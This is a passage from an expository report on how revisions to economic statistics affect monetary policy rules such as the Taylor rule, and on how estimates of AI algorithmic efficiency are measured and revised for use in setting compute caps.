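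The regression covers only 27 quarters, so this evidence is weaker than the slope of −0.01 suggests. By a rough calculation from their figures, pure noise would have produced a slope of about −0.3, and the estimated slope has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. The data therefore rule out pure noise, but they are consistent with noise accounting for up to a fifth of the variance of first figures.

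Early figures for the US money supply failed the same test and behaved like noise. To explain the difference, Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that the Federal Reserve may have been reluctant to use its judgement because it both measured the money supply and tried to control it. BEA's staff, by contrast, meet to review and adjust their estimates before publication.

### Correcting a noisy first figure

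If revisions are noise, a policymaker can improve on the published figure. The best straight-line prediction of *y* from *x* has the form μ + *b*(*x* − μ), where μ is the average of the series. The variance of its error is

var(y) − 2b cov(x, y) + b² var(x)

Setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives *b* = cov(*x*, *y*)/var(*x*). Under noise, *x* = *y* + *e*, so the covariance of *x* and *y* is var(*y*), and the variance of *x* is var(*y*) + var(*e*). Writing β for this best value of *b*, the correction is

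E[y|x] = μ + β(x − μ), with β = var(y) / (var(y) + var(noise))

This is the Kalman gain again, with the long-run average serving as the earlier estimate. If the quantities are normally distributed, no other correction based on the first figure is more accurate on average.

Suppose growth averages 2 percent, true growth has a variance of 4, and the noise has a variance of 1. Then β is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A first figure of 5 percent becomes 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 percent, and a first figure of −1 percent becomes −0.4 percent. A first figure of 2 percent does not change. The correction moves figures towards the average, and it is largest in booms and recessions, when policymakers watch the figures most closely.

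On average, the correction reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error modestly, from 1 point to 0.89. If the revisions are news of the same size, the correction instead raises the error to 1.06 points, so it is worth running the test first. Most revisions contain both news and noise, and economists estimate β as the slope from a regression of later figures on first figures. A slope close to 1 means the first figure needs no correction.

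### Evidence on bias and predictability

To estimate β, researchers need the first figures as the agencies published them. Ordinary databases overwrite these figures with each revision, so a downloaded series contains heavily revised figures for old quarters and nearly raw ones for recent quarters. Croushore and Stark (2001) described a real-time data set for the United States that keeps each vintage separately. Researchers can also use such data to test whether a forecasting method would have worked at the time. Croushore and Stark cite Robertson and Tallman's finding that a model using the index of leading indicators, as published at the time, forecast industrial production no better than one using past production alone.

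Aruoba's *Data Revisions are not Well-Behaved* (2008) examined more variables than Mankiw and Shapiro had and reached a much less favourable conclusion about US statistics. Revisions to major series did not average zero, were large compared with the series themselves, and were predictable from information available when the first figures came out. The working-paper version adds that professional forecasters ignored this predictability.

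The more recent GDP data show no such bias. Fixler and colleagues found that the average revision of real growth from the advance to the latest estimate was 0.00 points, and they concluded that revisions mostly reflect new information. Noise also averages out to zero, so the average alone doesn't confirm that conclusion. It shows only that adding a constant to every first figure would not have helped.

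Fixler and colleagues also describe a predictable revision whose cause is known. BEA's first monthly estimates of consumer price inflation used to depend on projections for services until a quarterly survey arrived. The staff kept these projections cautious to avoid overstating inflation, so later revisions were mostly upward. For 2000 to 2013, a forecaster could have corrected each first figure by adding the average revision. BEA has since begun to use payment-card records and other faster sources. For 2013 to 2022 the average revisions were small, some positive and some negative, so a correction based on the old pattern would have stopped working.

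### Payroll revisions in 2025 and 2026

Recent US employment figures show how hard it is to use such a pattern while it lasts. In September 2025, BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that the monthly survey had overstated employment in March of that year by 911,000 jobs. According to BLS, the likely causes were that some employers had reported more jobs to the survey than to the tax authorities, and that employers who didn't respond had fewer jobs than those who did. BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) put the final correction at 862,000 jobs, or 0.5 percent of the total, compared with an average of 0.2 percent over the previous ten years. Spread over the year to March 2025, the overstatement was about 72,000 jobs a month.

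BLS doesn't change its monthly employment series when it publishes a preliminary benchmark estimate. From September 2025 until February 2026, the official employment level was therefore too high by an amount BLS had already estimated publicly. That estimate was within 49,000 of the final one, so an analyst who subtracted it in September would have had a nearly correct level five months early.

Past benchmark corrections were a poor guide to the preliminary estimate of the next one. The correction for March 2024 had also been downward, by 598,000 jobs (BLS 2025). Someone who expected the pattern to continue might have lowered the March 2026 figure by the average of the two, 730,000. But BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimated a downward correction of only 79,000 for that month. Measured against that estimate, the adjusted figure would have been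 651,000 jobs too low, a far larger error than that of the official figure. The final correction is due in February 2027.

The formula for noise could not have helped much here because it assumes that errors average zero, and these errors had the same sign three times in a row and varied greatly in size.

BLS did not survey households in October 2025 because of the government shutdown, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month, and later revisions cannot supply one. A state-space model can still estimate the rate from the months on either side.

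### Several measurements of one quarter

After BEA has revised a figure twice, policymakers have three estimates of the same quarter. Whether the older ones are still useful depends on whether the revisions are news or noise. Suppose the advance estimate is 2 percent and the second estimate is 1 percent. If the revision is news, the second estimate already contains all the information in the first, and the best estimate is 1 percent. If each estimate instead contains independent noise of equal size, the average of 1.5 percent is better.

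Jan Jacobs and Simon van Norden built a model that allows for both. It treats each vintage as a separate measurement of one unobserved true value:

figure in a vintage = true value − news still to come + noise in that vintage

The Kalman filter then estimates the true value from all the vintages at once. The model's parameters come from an archive of past vintages. The model attributes more of the revisions to news if figures become more variable as an agency revises them, and more to noise if they become less variable. Because nobody observes the true value, the results depend partly on what the modeller assumes about it, for example how smoothly it changes over time.

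Kundan Kishor and Evan Koenig assume that figures are as good as they will get after a certain number of revisions. They first estimate how the economy behaves using only figures old enough to have reached that stage, then estimate how early figures relate to mature ones. A Kalman filter combines the two relationships to estimate what the most recent figures will be once they mature. This avoids the common forecasting mistake of feeding raw recent figures into a model fitted mostly to revised ones. The method works less well if a benchmark revision later changes the figures treated as mature.

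Sometimes the separate measurements come from different sources instead of different dates. Gross domestic income (GDI) adds up all the incomes earned in producing GDP, so the two should be equal, but BEA's estimates of them differ because they use largely separate data. The 2025 shutdown delayed the first figures for the third quarter until 23 December, twelve weeks after the quarter ended, and BEA then published both together. Real GDP had grown 4.3 percent and real GDI 2.4 percent.

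BEA also publishes the simple average of GDP and GDI growth, which was 3.4 percent. If the errors in both measures were independent noise, a better average would weight each one by the inverse of its noise variance. We can roughly estimate the noise from the standard deviation of revisions between the third and latest estimates, which is 1.67 percentage points for GDP and 2.40 for GDI, both before adjustment for inflation. That gives GDP a weight of 0.67 and puts growth at 3.7 percent.

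Fixler and colleagues report that from the third to the latest estimate, GDP changed by 1.26 points, GDI by 1.91, and the simple average of the two by 1.41. They call the average more reliable than either measure because its revisions are no larger, but these figures show larger revisions for the average than for GDP. The average could still be closer to the truth, since the size of revisions is an imperfect measure of accuracy. An inaccurate estimate that is never revised, for example, has a revision of zero.

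### Uncertainty bands for past growth

The Bank of England's fan charts used shaded bands to show the range of likely GDP growth rates, both in the forecast and for past quarters that already had official figures. Most GDP charts show the past as a single line and show uncertainty only in the forecast. The Bank's bands for past quarters showed where it expected the figures to end up after revision. These bands were usually widest for the most recent quarters, and their centre could differ from the published figure.

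The revision statistics give a simple band of this kind for the Federal Reserve's meeting of 18 March 2026. The committee had a second estimate of 0.7 percent growth for the last quarter of 2025. Between 1999 and 2022, revisions from the second to the latest estimate had a standard deviation of 1.50 points and an average close to zero. If they are normally distributed, 90 percent of them fall within 1.645 × 1.50, or about 2.5, points of zero. The band therefore runs from −1.8 to 3.2 percent, from a clear contraction to a healthy expansion.

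This band is approximate. The pandemic quarters in the sample make it wider than a calm period would justify. But the figures for recent years have not been through all their revisions, so the statistics may understate the true uncertainty.

The level of output can also be more uncertain than the bands around growth suggest. In September 2023, the UK's Office for National Statistics raised its growth estimates for both 2020 and 2021. Its earlier figures had put output at the end of 2021 below its pre-pandemic level, and the new ones put it above. Revisions to successive periods accumulate in the level when they have the same sign, as these did. Central banks have to allow for this when they estimate the output gap, and errors in yearly estimates of AI efficiency accumulate in the same way.

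## How policy rules cope with data that will be revised

A policy rule is a formula that sets a policy instrument, such as an interest rate, from measured data. Central banks don't follow such rules mechanically, but economists use them to work out what an error in the data does to policy. The best-known rule is the one John Taylor proposed in 1993 for the federal funds rate, which is the rate the Federal Reserve controls:

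R = r* + π + 0.5(π − π*) + 0.5y

Here *R* is the recommended rate, π is inflation over the past year, π* is the inflation target and *y* is the output gap in percent. The remaining term, *r**, is the equilibrium real rate: the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. Taylor set both *r** and π* at 2 percent, which simplifies the rule to

R = 1 + 1.5π + 0.5y

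If inflation is 3 percent and the output gap is zero, the rule gives a rate of 5.5 percent. If the central bank wrongly believes that output is 4 percent below its sustainable level, the rule gives 3.5 percent, which is 2 points lower.

An error that persists also changes where inflation ends up. Inflation is stable only when the gap is zero and the interest rate equals *r** + π. Suppose the gap is in fact zero but the bank always measures it *x* points too low. Then 2 + π = 1 + 1.5π − 0.5*x*, and so π = 2 + *x*. A permanent 4-point error leaves inflation at 6 percent instead of 2. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, gives the general formula for a rule with coefficient β on inflation and γ on the gap:

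inflation above target = γx / (β − 1)

### The Taylor rule with the data of the time

Taylor's rule became popular partly because it closely matched actual US interest rates from 1987 to 1992. But Taylor calculated the rule's recommended rates from figures the Federal Reserve did not have in those years. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, Orphanides (1997) reconstructed what the rule would have recommended each quarter with the information available then. He took inflation and output from the mid-quarter edition of the Greenbook, the forecast Federal Reserve staff prepare for each rate-setting meeting. For potential output, the level the economy can sustain, he used the staff's estimate at the time.

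He then compared the results with those the same rule gave using the data available in late 1994. The difference had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points and reached almost 2 points. The real-time rate was usually lower, mainly because the staff had estimated more slack in the economy than the later data showed. Their real-time estimates of the output gap averaged −1.25 percent, compared with −0.23 percent in the later data.

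The rule also fit the actual interest rate much less closely with real-time data. The gap between the rule's rate and the actual rate had a standard deviation of 0.68 percentage points, compared with 0.52 with the later data. Guessing that the rate would stay at the previous quarter's level would have been more accurate than the real-time rule, with a standard deviation of 0.54.

Even the direction of a deviation from the rule can depend on the data vintage. In later data, the Federal Reserve seemed to have kept its rate below the one the rule prescribed in 1992, and some observers explained this as a response to financial strains. But in the data available at the time, the rate was above the prescribed one throughout that year, so they were explaining a deviation in the wrong direction.

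A central bank could avoid forecasts by applying the rule to the last published quarter, but Orphanides found that this helps only a little. Over the year after a decision, changes in the rule's recommendation for the original quarter had a standard deviation of 0.67 points, and the largest was 1.7 points. Much of this change came from revisions to figures already published.

### Why better GDP data would not fix the output gap

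To calculate an output gap, economists split output into a trend and a deviation from it. This is hardest for the most recent data. Suppose output has grown by 3 percent a year for a long time and then grows by 1 percent. If the trend is still 3 percent, output is 2 percent below it. If the trend has slowed to 1 percent, the gap is zero. Even perfect GDP data for that year would fit both readings, so economists need data from later years to tell which is right.

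Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, measured how much this matters by applying eight methods of estimating the trend to US output from 1966 to 1997. They used the vintage available in each quarter and compared the results with estimates from the data of early 2000. To isolate the effect of revisions to GDP, they also ran each method on the 2000 data cut off at each quarter in turn. This run and the real-time run cover the same quarters, so only the revisions make them differ. The table gives results for five of the methods, in percentage points except for the last column.

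| Method | Standard deviation of the final gap | Typical revision of the real-time gap | Part due to revised GDP | Quarters in which the real-time gap had the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight trend line | 3.87 | 5.12 | 1.44 | 49% |
| Trend line with a break in 1973 | 2.58 | 1.78 | 1.10 | 22% |
| Hodrick–Prescott filter (a smoothed trend) | 1.65 | 1.83 | 0.66 | 41% |
| Harvey–Clark (a state-space model) | 2.17 | 1.82 | 0.66 | 34% |
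| Gerlach–Smets (the same, with inflation added) | 1.95 | 2.17 | 2.05 | 41% |

The typical (root-mean-square) revision was about as large as the gap itself. In seven of the eight methods, revised GDP figures alone would have produced a revision 28 to 62 percent as large as the full revision. The exception is the Gerlach–Smets model, whose estimated parameters were so unstable that this percentage means little. Adding inflation data did not make the estimates more reliable, although in theory it should help show when an economy is overheating.

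Around the peaks of business cycles, all eight methods underestimated the output gap on average, seven of them by more than 1.5 points. With Taylor's coefficient of 0.5, an error that size lowers the recommended interest rate by more than 0.75 points just when the economy is running hottest. Staff judgement did not solve the problem, since the Federal Reserve's own estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s were typically revised by 2.84 points, more than the gap's standard deviation of 2.44 points.

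Orphanides had found that revised output figures explained most of the change in the gap within a year. The two results are compatible because estimates of the trend change little from one quarter to the next, but the changes add up in the same direction over several years.

### Acting on the best estimate

The simplest response is to estimate the gap as well as possible and then treat the estimate as true. Suppose next year's gap will be *x* if the central bank does nothing, and the bank can lower it by an amount *u*. The cost is the square of whatever gap remains. The bank has an unbiased estimate x̂, whose error has variance *V*. The expected cost is

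E[(x − u)²] = (x̂ − u)² + V

Nothing the bank does changes *V*, so the best choice is *u* = x̂ however large *V* is. Economists call this certainty equivalence. Svensson and Woodford (2003), in *Indicator Variables for Optimal Policy*, derive it for models with many variables, in which households and firms also look ahead. The best policy has the form

instrument = F × best estimate of the state of the economy

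where the coefficients *F* are the same as if the bank could observe the economy perfectly. The estimate comes from a Kalman filter, and its weights do not depend on the bank's goals. Forecasters can therefore produce it without knowing how much the committee cares about inflation compared with output.

The result needs a linear economy, a quadratic cost and known values for the model's coefficients. Svensson and Woodford also assume that the central bank and the public have the same information. Their *Indicator Variables for Optimal Policy under Asymmetric Information* (2001) shows that if the public knows more, certainty equivalence still holds, but estimation and policy can no longer be separated. According to Swanson's *Optimal nonlinear policy* (2006), economists usually also assume that shocks and prior beliefs are normally distributed. Without normality, the best estimate is generally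 no longer a fixed weighted average of the data.

The quadratic cost is the condition most likely to fail outside monetary policy. It treats a gap of +2 as exactly as bad as a gap of −2. Suppose instead that overheating costs three times as much as slack of the same size, and that the gap will be +2 or −2 with equal probability. The expected cost is now

½[3(2 − u)² + (2 + u)²]

which is lowest at *u* = 1, even though the best estimate of the gap is zero. If the two possibilities are +4 and −4, the best *u* is 2. So when one kind of error is worse than the other, greater uncertainty justifies a larger margin on the safe side, which matters for a compute cap if setting it too high is the worse mistake.

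### Responding less to a noisy figure

Most simple rules use published figures directly, without filtering them first. Orphanides (1998), in *Monetary Policy Evaluation With Noisy Information*, shows what happens then. Let the true inflation rate be the published one plus an error *x*, and the true gap be the published one plus an error *z*. A bank that applies Taylor's coefficients to the published figures ends up with a real interest rate of

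r* + 0.5(π − π*) + 0.5y − (1.5x + 0.5z)

The term in brackets is pure measurement error. It moves the interest rate for no economic reason, which disturbs output and inflation. Smaller coefficients reduce this disturbance but also weaken the response to real changes in the economy, so the best rule balances these two effects.

The compromise follows from the correction for noisy first figures, which multiplies a figure's distance from its average by β, the share of its variance that is not noise. If the gap averages zero, a bank that would respond to the true gap with a coefficient of 0.5 should respond to the published gap with 0.5β, which is 0.25 when noise accounts for half the published figure's variance. Filtering the figure and then responding to the estimate with 0.5 gives the same policy, so a bank that filters its data and also halves its coefficient corrects for the same noise twice.

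Noise in one indicator is also a reason to respond more strongly to the others. *On Signal Extraction and Non-Certainty-Equivalence in Optimal Monetary Policy Rules* (Swanson, 2000) models a central bank that infers the state of the economy from its previous estimate, the measured output gap and unexpected inflation. If all three are equally reliable, each gets a weight of one third. If the noise variance of the output gap rises fourfold, its weight falls to 1/9, and the other two rise to 4/9 each. A bank that grew less sure of the output gap would then respond more to inflation rather than become passive.

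Swanson also criticises the way Orphanides modelled data errors. Weaker coefficients are right only if revisions are noise and not news.

Where errors do behave like noise, the recommended cut can be large. Orphanides matched the noise in his model to the errors of the 1980s and early 1990s. For a policymaker who cares equally about inflation and output, a permanent 1-point error in the gap would add 0.84 points of inflation under the best rule for perfect information, and 0.47 points under the best rule that takes the noise into account. When the data were noisy, the first rule made both inflation and output about 10 percent more variable than the second. The model has only two equations, so these results are better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

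### When the effect of the instrument is uncertain

So far the central bank has known exactly what its instrument does. In 1967 William Brainard examined what happens when it does not. Suppose an action *u* changes output by *bu*, and the bank wants a change of *y**. The effect *b* has mean b̄ and variance σ². The expected squared miss is

E[(bu − y*)²] = (b̄u − y*)² + σ²u²

Unlike *V* in the earlier example, the last term grows with *u*, because a larger action makes the outcome less certain. Setting the derivative to zero gives

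u = b̄y* / (b̄² + σ²)

Suppose the bank wants to raise output by 2 points, and the effect *b* is either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, so that b̄ = 1 and σ = 0.5. If the bank knew the effect was 1, it would choose *u* = 2. Under uncertainty, Brainard's formula gives *u* = 2/1.25 = 1.6. The bank aims to fall short on average to reduce the risk of overshooting.

This reason for caution is separate from the problem of noisy data. Better statistics on current output would not reduce σ, which depends on how well the bank understands the effect of its own decisions. Swanson notes that several simulation studies found that this uncertainty has only a small effect on monetary policy, and that the direction of the effect becomes ambiguous once more than one coefficient is uncertain.

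### Rules that respond only to changes

The output gap and the equilibrium real rate are both levels that nobody observes. Orphanides and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, open with an old remark that a natural rate is an abstraction, and "like faith, it is seen by its works". A difference rule does without both levels. In a version that Orphanides and Williams (2005), in *Monetary Policy with Imperfect Knowledge*, describe, the change in the interest rate depends on inflation and on the change in the unemployment rate *U*:

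Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ + a(πₜ − π*) − c(Uₜ − Uₜ₋₁)

The central bank raises its rate while inflation is above target or unemployment is falling. It doesn't need to know which level of unemployment is sustainable, because a constant error in estimating that level cancels out when the bank responds to changes in unemployment.

Errors in real-time output gaps are not constant, but they are persistent enough that a policy rule can reduce their effect by responding to the change in the gap instead of its level. If an error has standard deviation *s* and a correlation of ρ with the previous quarter's error, the quarterly change in the error has standard deviation *s*√(2(1 − ρ)). For the Hodrick–Prescott filter, Orphanides and van Norden report *s* = 1.81 percentage points and ρ = 0.93, so the error in the quarterly change has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

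Model tests support such rules. Orphanides and Williams found that difference rules did well whether or not the bank and the public understood the economy, while Taylor rules designed for perfect knowledge did very poorly when knowledge was imperfect. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty*, found that the best difference rule from each of four models was also close to the best in the other three. More complicated rules usually failed outside the model they were designed for. Underestimating the errors in estimates of natural rates does much more harm than overestimating them, according to a 2003 version of the paper on unknown natural rates.

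Difference rules have a weakness of their own, which appears in the two-equation model from Orphanides's 1998 paper:

πₜ = πₜ₋₁ + αyₜ

yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ − ξ(rₜ₋₁ − r*)

Inflation rises when output is above its sustainable level, and a high real rate *r* lowers output half a year later. Suppose α = 0.2, ρ = 0.8 and ξ = 0.5 (invented values). If the bank sets *r* − *r** to 0.5 times excess inflation plus 0.5 times the output gap, the economy settles down after a shock. If it instead uses a difference rule, changing *r* each half-year by 0.5 times excess inflation plus 0.5 times the change in the gap, the economy swings in cycles of about ten years, each more than twice as large as the last. This happens because the bank keeps raising the rate until inflation is back at its target, and by then the rate is far too high. People in this model don't look ahead. If they did, they would expect the rate to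 keep rising and cut their spending earlier, so the bank wouldn't have to raise it as much. The case for difference rules therefore depends partly on how far ahead people look.

### When uncertainty calls for stronger action

Caution is not always the right response to uncertainty. Ulf Söderström showed in 2002 that a central bank should react more strongly if it is unsure how persistent inflation is. A small example shows why. Inflation will be 2 points above target next year unless the bank acts. An action *u* lowers it to 2 − *u*, and a share ρ of what remains carries over into the following year. The cost is the sum of squared excess inflation in both years, plus *u*² for the harm the action does to output:

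(2 − u)² + ρ²(2 − u)² + u²

If the bank knows that ρ is 0.8, the best action is 1.24. Now suppose ρ is either 0.4 or 1.2 with equal probability. Its average is still 0.8, but the average of ρ² rises from 0.64 to 0.80, and the best action rises to 1.29. The bank responds more strongly because any remaining inflation will grow by itself if ρ is 1.2.

Robust control, a method from engineering, goes further by dropping the probabilities and minimizing the loss in the worst case. Here the worst case is a ρ of 1.2, and the best action is 1.42. In Brainard's example, the same method removes the caution altogether and gives *u* = 2. Output then changes by 1 or 3 points, so the bank misses its goal of 2 by one point either way. With Brainard's *u* = 1.6, it could miss by 1.2 points.

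Brainard's formula also assumes that *b* is unrelated to other shocks. If an additional shock *e* affects output and has a covariance of *k* with *b*, the best action becomes

u = (b̄y* − k) / (b̄² + σ²)

If the instrument tends to be strong when other shocks pull output down, *k* is negative, and the best action is larger than in Brainard's formula. A central bank can therefore rely on the advice to be careful when uncertain only if it knows which quantity is uncertain. Uncertainty about the instrument's strength usually favours a smaller step, but uncertainty about whether a problem will grow by itself favours a larger one.

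### The dispute over the inflation of the 1970s

US inflation rose from the mid-1960s and stayed high through the 1970s. One explanation is that the Federal Reserve reacted too weakly. Clarida, Galí and Gertler estimated that before Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by only 0.75 to 0.80 points for each extra point of expected inflation. When the increase is less than one point, real interest rates fall as expected inflation rises, which stimulates the economy further. Taylor found that the Federal Reserve set rates lower than his own rule implied.

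Both studies used data published long after the policy decisions. In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, Orphanides (2000) recalculated the Taylor rule for 1968 to 1979 from figures the government published at the time, and the rule came surprisingly close to actual policy. The official output gap was too low by about 2 points in 1969 and by more than 10 points in 1975. These errors made the rule's rate from 1 to more than 5 points lower than later data imply.

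Most of the error came from the trend. In 1970, officials assumed that potential output would grow by 4.3 percent a year, about as fast as actual output had grown in the 1950s and 1960s. From 1970 to 1998, output grew by an average of only 2.8 percent. Officials lowered their assumption in steps but did not reach 3 percent until 1979. Errors in the output figures also mattered more than usual and could explain as much as 5 points of the gap error in 1975.

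Orphanides then estimated the Federal Reserve's behaviour from its own staff forecasts and found a response coefficient on expected inflation of 1.64 before 1979, about twice the earlier estimates. In the staff's figures, slack grew as inflation rose, so the Fed had reason to raise rates because of inflation and to lower them because of slack. The later data show no such slack, which makes the low interest rates look like indifference to inflation. The estimate falls to 0.94 if the regression leaves out the output gap.

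On this account, the Federal Reserve's mistake was to respond strongly to a badly measured gap. The formula γ*x*/(β − 1) implies that the average error of 4.9 points before mid-1979 would have added about 4.4 points to inflation. After 1979 the Fed responded less than half as strongly to the gap, and under that rule the same error would have added about 1.7 points.

The real-time evidence makes a perverse response to inflation doubtful, but it does not rule out a weak one. Expected inflation and the perceived gap moved together so closely that the estimate of 1.64 has a wide margin of error. The staff's forecasts may also differ from what committee members believed. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems, because a stronger response to inflation and a weaker response to the gap both reduce γ/(β − 1). Under Taylor's coefficients, a permanent 4-point error in the estimated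 gap adds 4 points to inflation. Raising the inflation coefficient from 1.5 to 2, or halving the gap coefficient, cuts that to 2 points.

Svensson and Woodford argue that a central bank should respond to the output gap even when it is hard to measure. In their model, the bank responds fully to its best estimate, which already gives little weight to a noisy indicator. But the model assumes the bank knows the true coefficients of the economy and the variance of the noise. In 1970 nobody knew that productivity growth had slowed, and a filter built on the old trend would have kept producing estimates of the gap that were too low.

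### Rate decisions during the 2025 shutdown

The US government shutdown that began in October 2025 stopped most official statistics, including the monthly employment report. The Federal Reserve still cut its rate by a quarter point on 29 October. At the press conference, Chair Jerome Powell warned that another cut in December was far from certain. He compared setting policy without the usual data to driving in fog, where a driver slows down.

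Under certainty equivalence, missing data alone are no reason to move less. Powell's comparison makes sense if the missing figures will arrive within a few weeks and a mistaken cut would be hard to reverse. The simple models include neither condition. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, argued in November that private surveys and the remaining public data were good enough to act on, and supported a further cut.

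The committee cut interest rates again on 10 December. By then some employment figures had arrived, showing average gains of about 40,000 jobs a month since April. Powell said the Federal Reserve thought these figures were too high by about 60,000 a month, so employment had probably been falling by about 20,000 a month. He corrected the published figure for a suspected bias and based the decision on the result. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, voted against the cut because he wanted to wait for the delayed data, especially on inflation.

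## What is known about AI efficiency, how late it arrives and how it has been revised

During the 2025 shutdown, the Federal Reserve knew which figures were missing and could expect most of them within weeks. Estimates of AI efficiency, however, have no release schedule, because researchers publish them when they finish a study. Each study has its own data, method and definition of efficiency. Between studies, other evidence arrives sooner but measures efficiency less directly.

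| Indicator | Reference period | Delay | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores of new models | The end of the model's training | Short after release, but release comes after training | Developers tune models to the tests, and the training compute is often unknown |
| Prices at fixed performance | The current week or month | About a month | Prices also reflect cheaper chips, profit margins and the cost of running a model |
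| Open models with disclosed compute | The end of the model's training | Short after release | The compute figure may leave out a larger model that helped to train this one |
| Developers' own statements | Often unspecified | Irregular | Outsiders cannot check the method |
| Retrospective studies | An average over several years | Up to about two years after the last data | Few models and strong statistical assumptions |

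### Evidence that arrives between studies

Measuring a model's efficiency requires its release date and training compute as well as its test scores, and outsiders often have to guess the compute. Developers can also inflate measured progress by tuning a model to popular tests without improving it equally at real work. According to Epoch AI's post, this justifies only slightly more scepticism, because models that improve on tests also improve elsewhere to some extent.

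Prices are available more often. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, built a price index from weekly data on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached each level of test performance. The price per token (roughly a word fragment) fell by about 97 percent a year. But answers became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the cost of a given performance fell by 94 percent a year, or about 16-fold.

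Only part of that fall comes from better software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a calculation by Hans Gundlach and three colleagues that removes the effect of cheaper hardware from the prices of open models. The remaining gain is 3.2× a year (90 percent interval 1.5× to 6.8×). Both figures concern the compute needed to run a model, which can fall while training compute rises. For example, a developer can train a small model for longer to match a larger one that costs more to run.

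OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as the much older GPT-3, but it does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The Epoch AI post uses the scores of other GPT models to convert this improvement into compute, and estimates an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year.

Such comparisons mislead when a developer has trained the small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute, but the 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model. This omission matters under a compute cap because developers could still distil from existing large models but could not train a larger one to distil from.

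Developers' statements offer little evidence in practice, though they could be the best source because developers know their own compute and test results. Anthropic's safety policy puts the gain from post-training, the training done after a model's main training phase, at 3× a year. Anthropic calls this an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it, as Epoch AI points out.

### What the studies measure

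The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, including how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia and another standard collection. Their starting point is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error *L* to its number of parameters *N* and the amount of training text *D*. They added two terms for progress over time:

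L = (A/Nᵅ) × e^(−at) + (B/Dᵝ) × e^(−bt)

Here *t* is the number of years since a base date, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the data. If *a* and *b* are positive, a later model needs fewer parameters and less text to reach the same error. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the two gains combine as

1/(halving time of compute) = 1/(halving time of parameters) + 1/(halving time of text)

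For example, if the parameters needed for a given error halved every 24 months and the text needed halved every 12, the compute needed would halve every 8 months. The study's main result for compute is also a halving every 8 months, which is a gain of 2.8× a year, usually rounded to 3×.

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimate much too high or too low. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the estimate.

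MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies a simpler method to models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median estimate is 16× a year, and an average with subjective weights is 60×. The post's overall forecast for the following year was about 20×.

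Lines like these can rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model of similar ability, and took about a fifth of the compute. If that monthly rate held for a year, the gain would be a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. Such accidents distort the estimate less over a longer period. If a researcher's guess about one model's compute is wrong by a factor of two, the measured annual gain is wrong by a factor of two when the models are one year apart, but only by 7 percent when they are ten years apart. The long studies are therefore more stable, but they describe an average that is years old.

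Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression separates the effect of compute from progress shared by all developers and from the advantages of particular developers. Shared progress amounted to 7.5× between the first and last of three periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 19 months apart, so the annual rate is roughly 3.5×.

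The same data give very different results for the most efficient models. The least compute that any major developer used to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold if small developers are included. This suggests that much of the gap between 3× and MIRI's 60× comes from a difference in definition rather than from faster progress in recent years. The most efficient models matter more than the average for a compute cap, because a single developer with unusually good methods can reach the level of capability the cap is meant to prevent.

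Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments instead of historical data, training small models with older and newer designs and extrapolating the differences to large ones. The table also includes two estimates from Epoch AI's overview, which doesn't give their data periods. One is by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and the other is by Ho, Denain and colleagues, who place models on a common scale across many tests. The table also includes the best guess of Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI post and jointly led the 2024 study.

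| Published | Source | Data period | Gain per year | Interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5.3× (95%) | Compute for a given accuracy in predicting text, without post-training |
| Late 2025 | Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | not listed | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) | Mostly the main training phase |
| Late 2025 | Ho, Denain and colleagues | not listed | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%) | Mostly the main training phase |
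| Late 2025 | Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.23× | – | Known design changes, at the compute of leading models |
| December 2025 | MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (80%), for the forecast of 20× | Least compute used to reach a given capability |
| February 2026 | Epoch AI | judgement from earlier studies | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | All training compute, including post-training |
| February 2026 | Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | about 3.5× | – | Progress shared by all developers |
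| October 2026 | Tadepalli | four earlier estimates, pooled | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | Mainly the compute needed to run a model |

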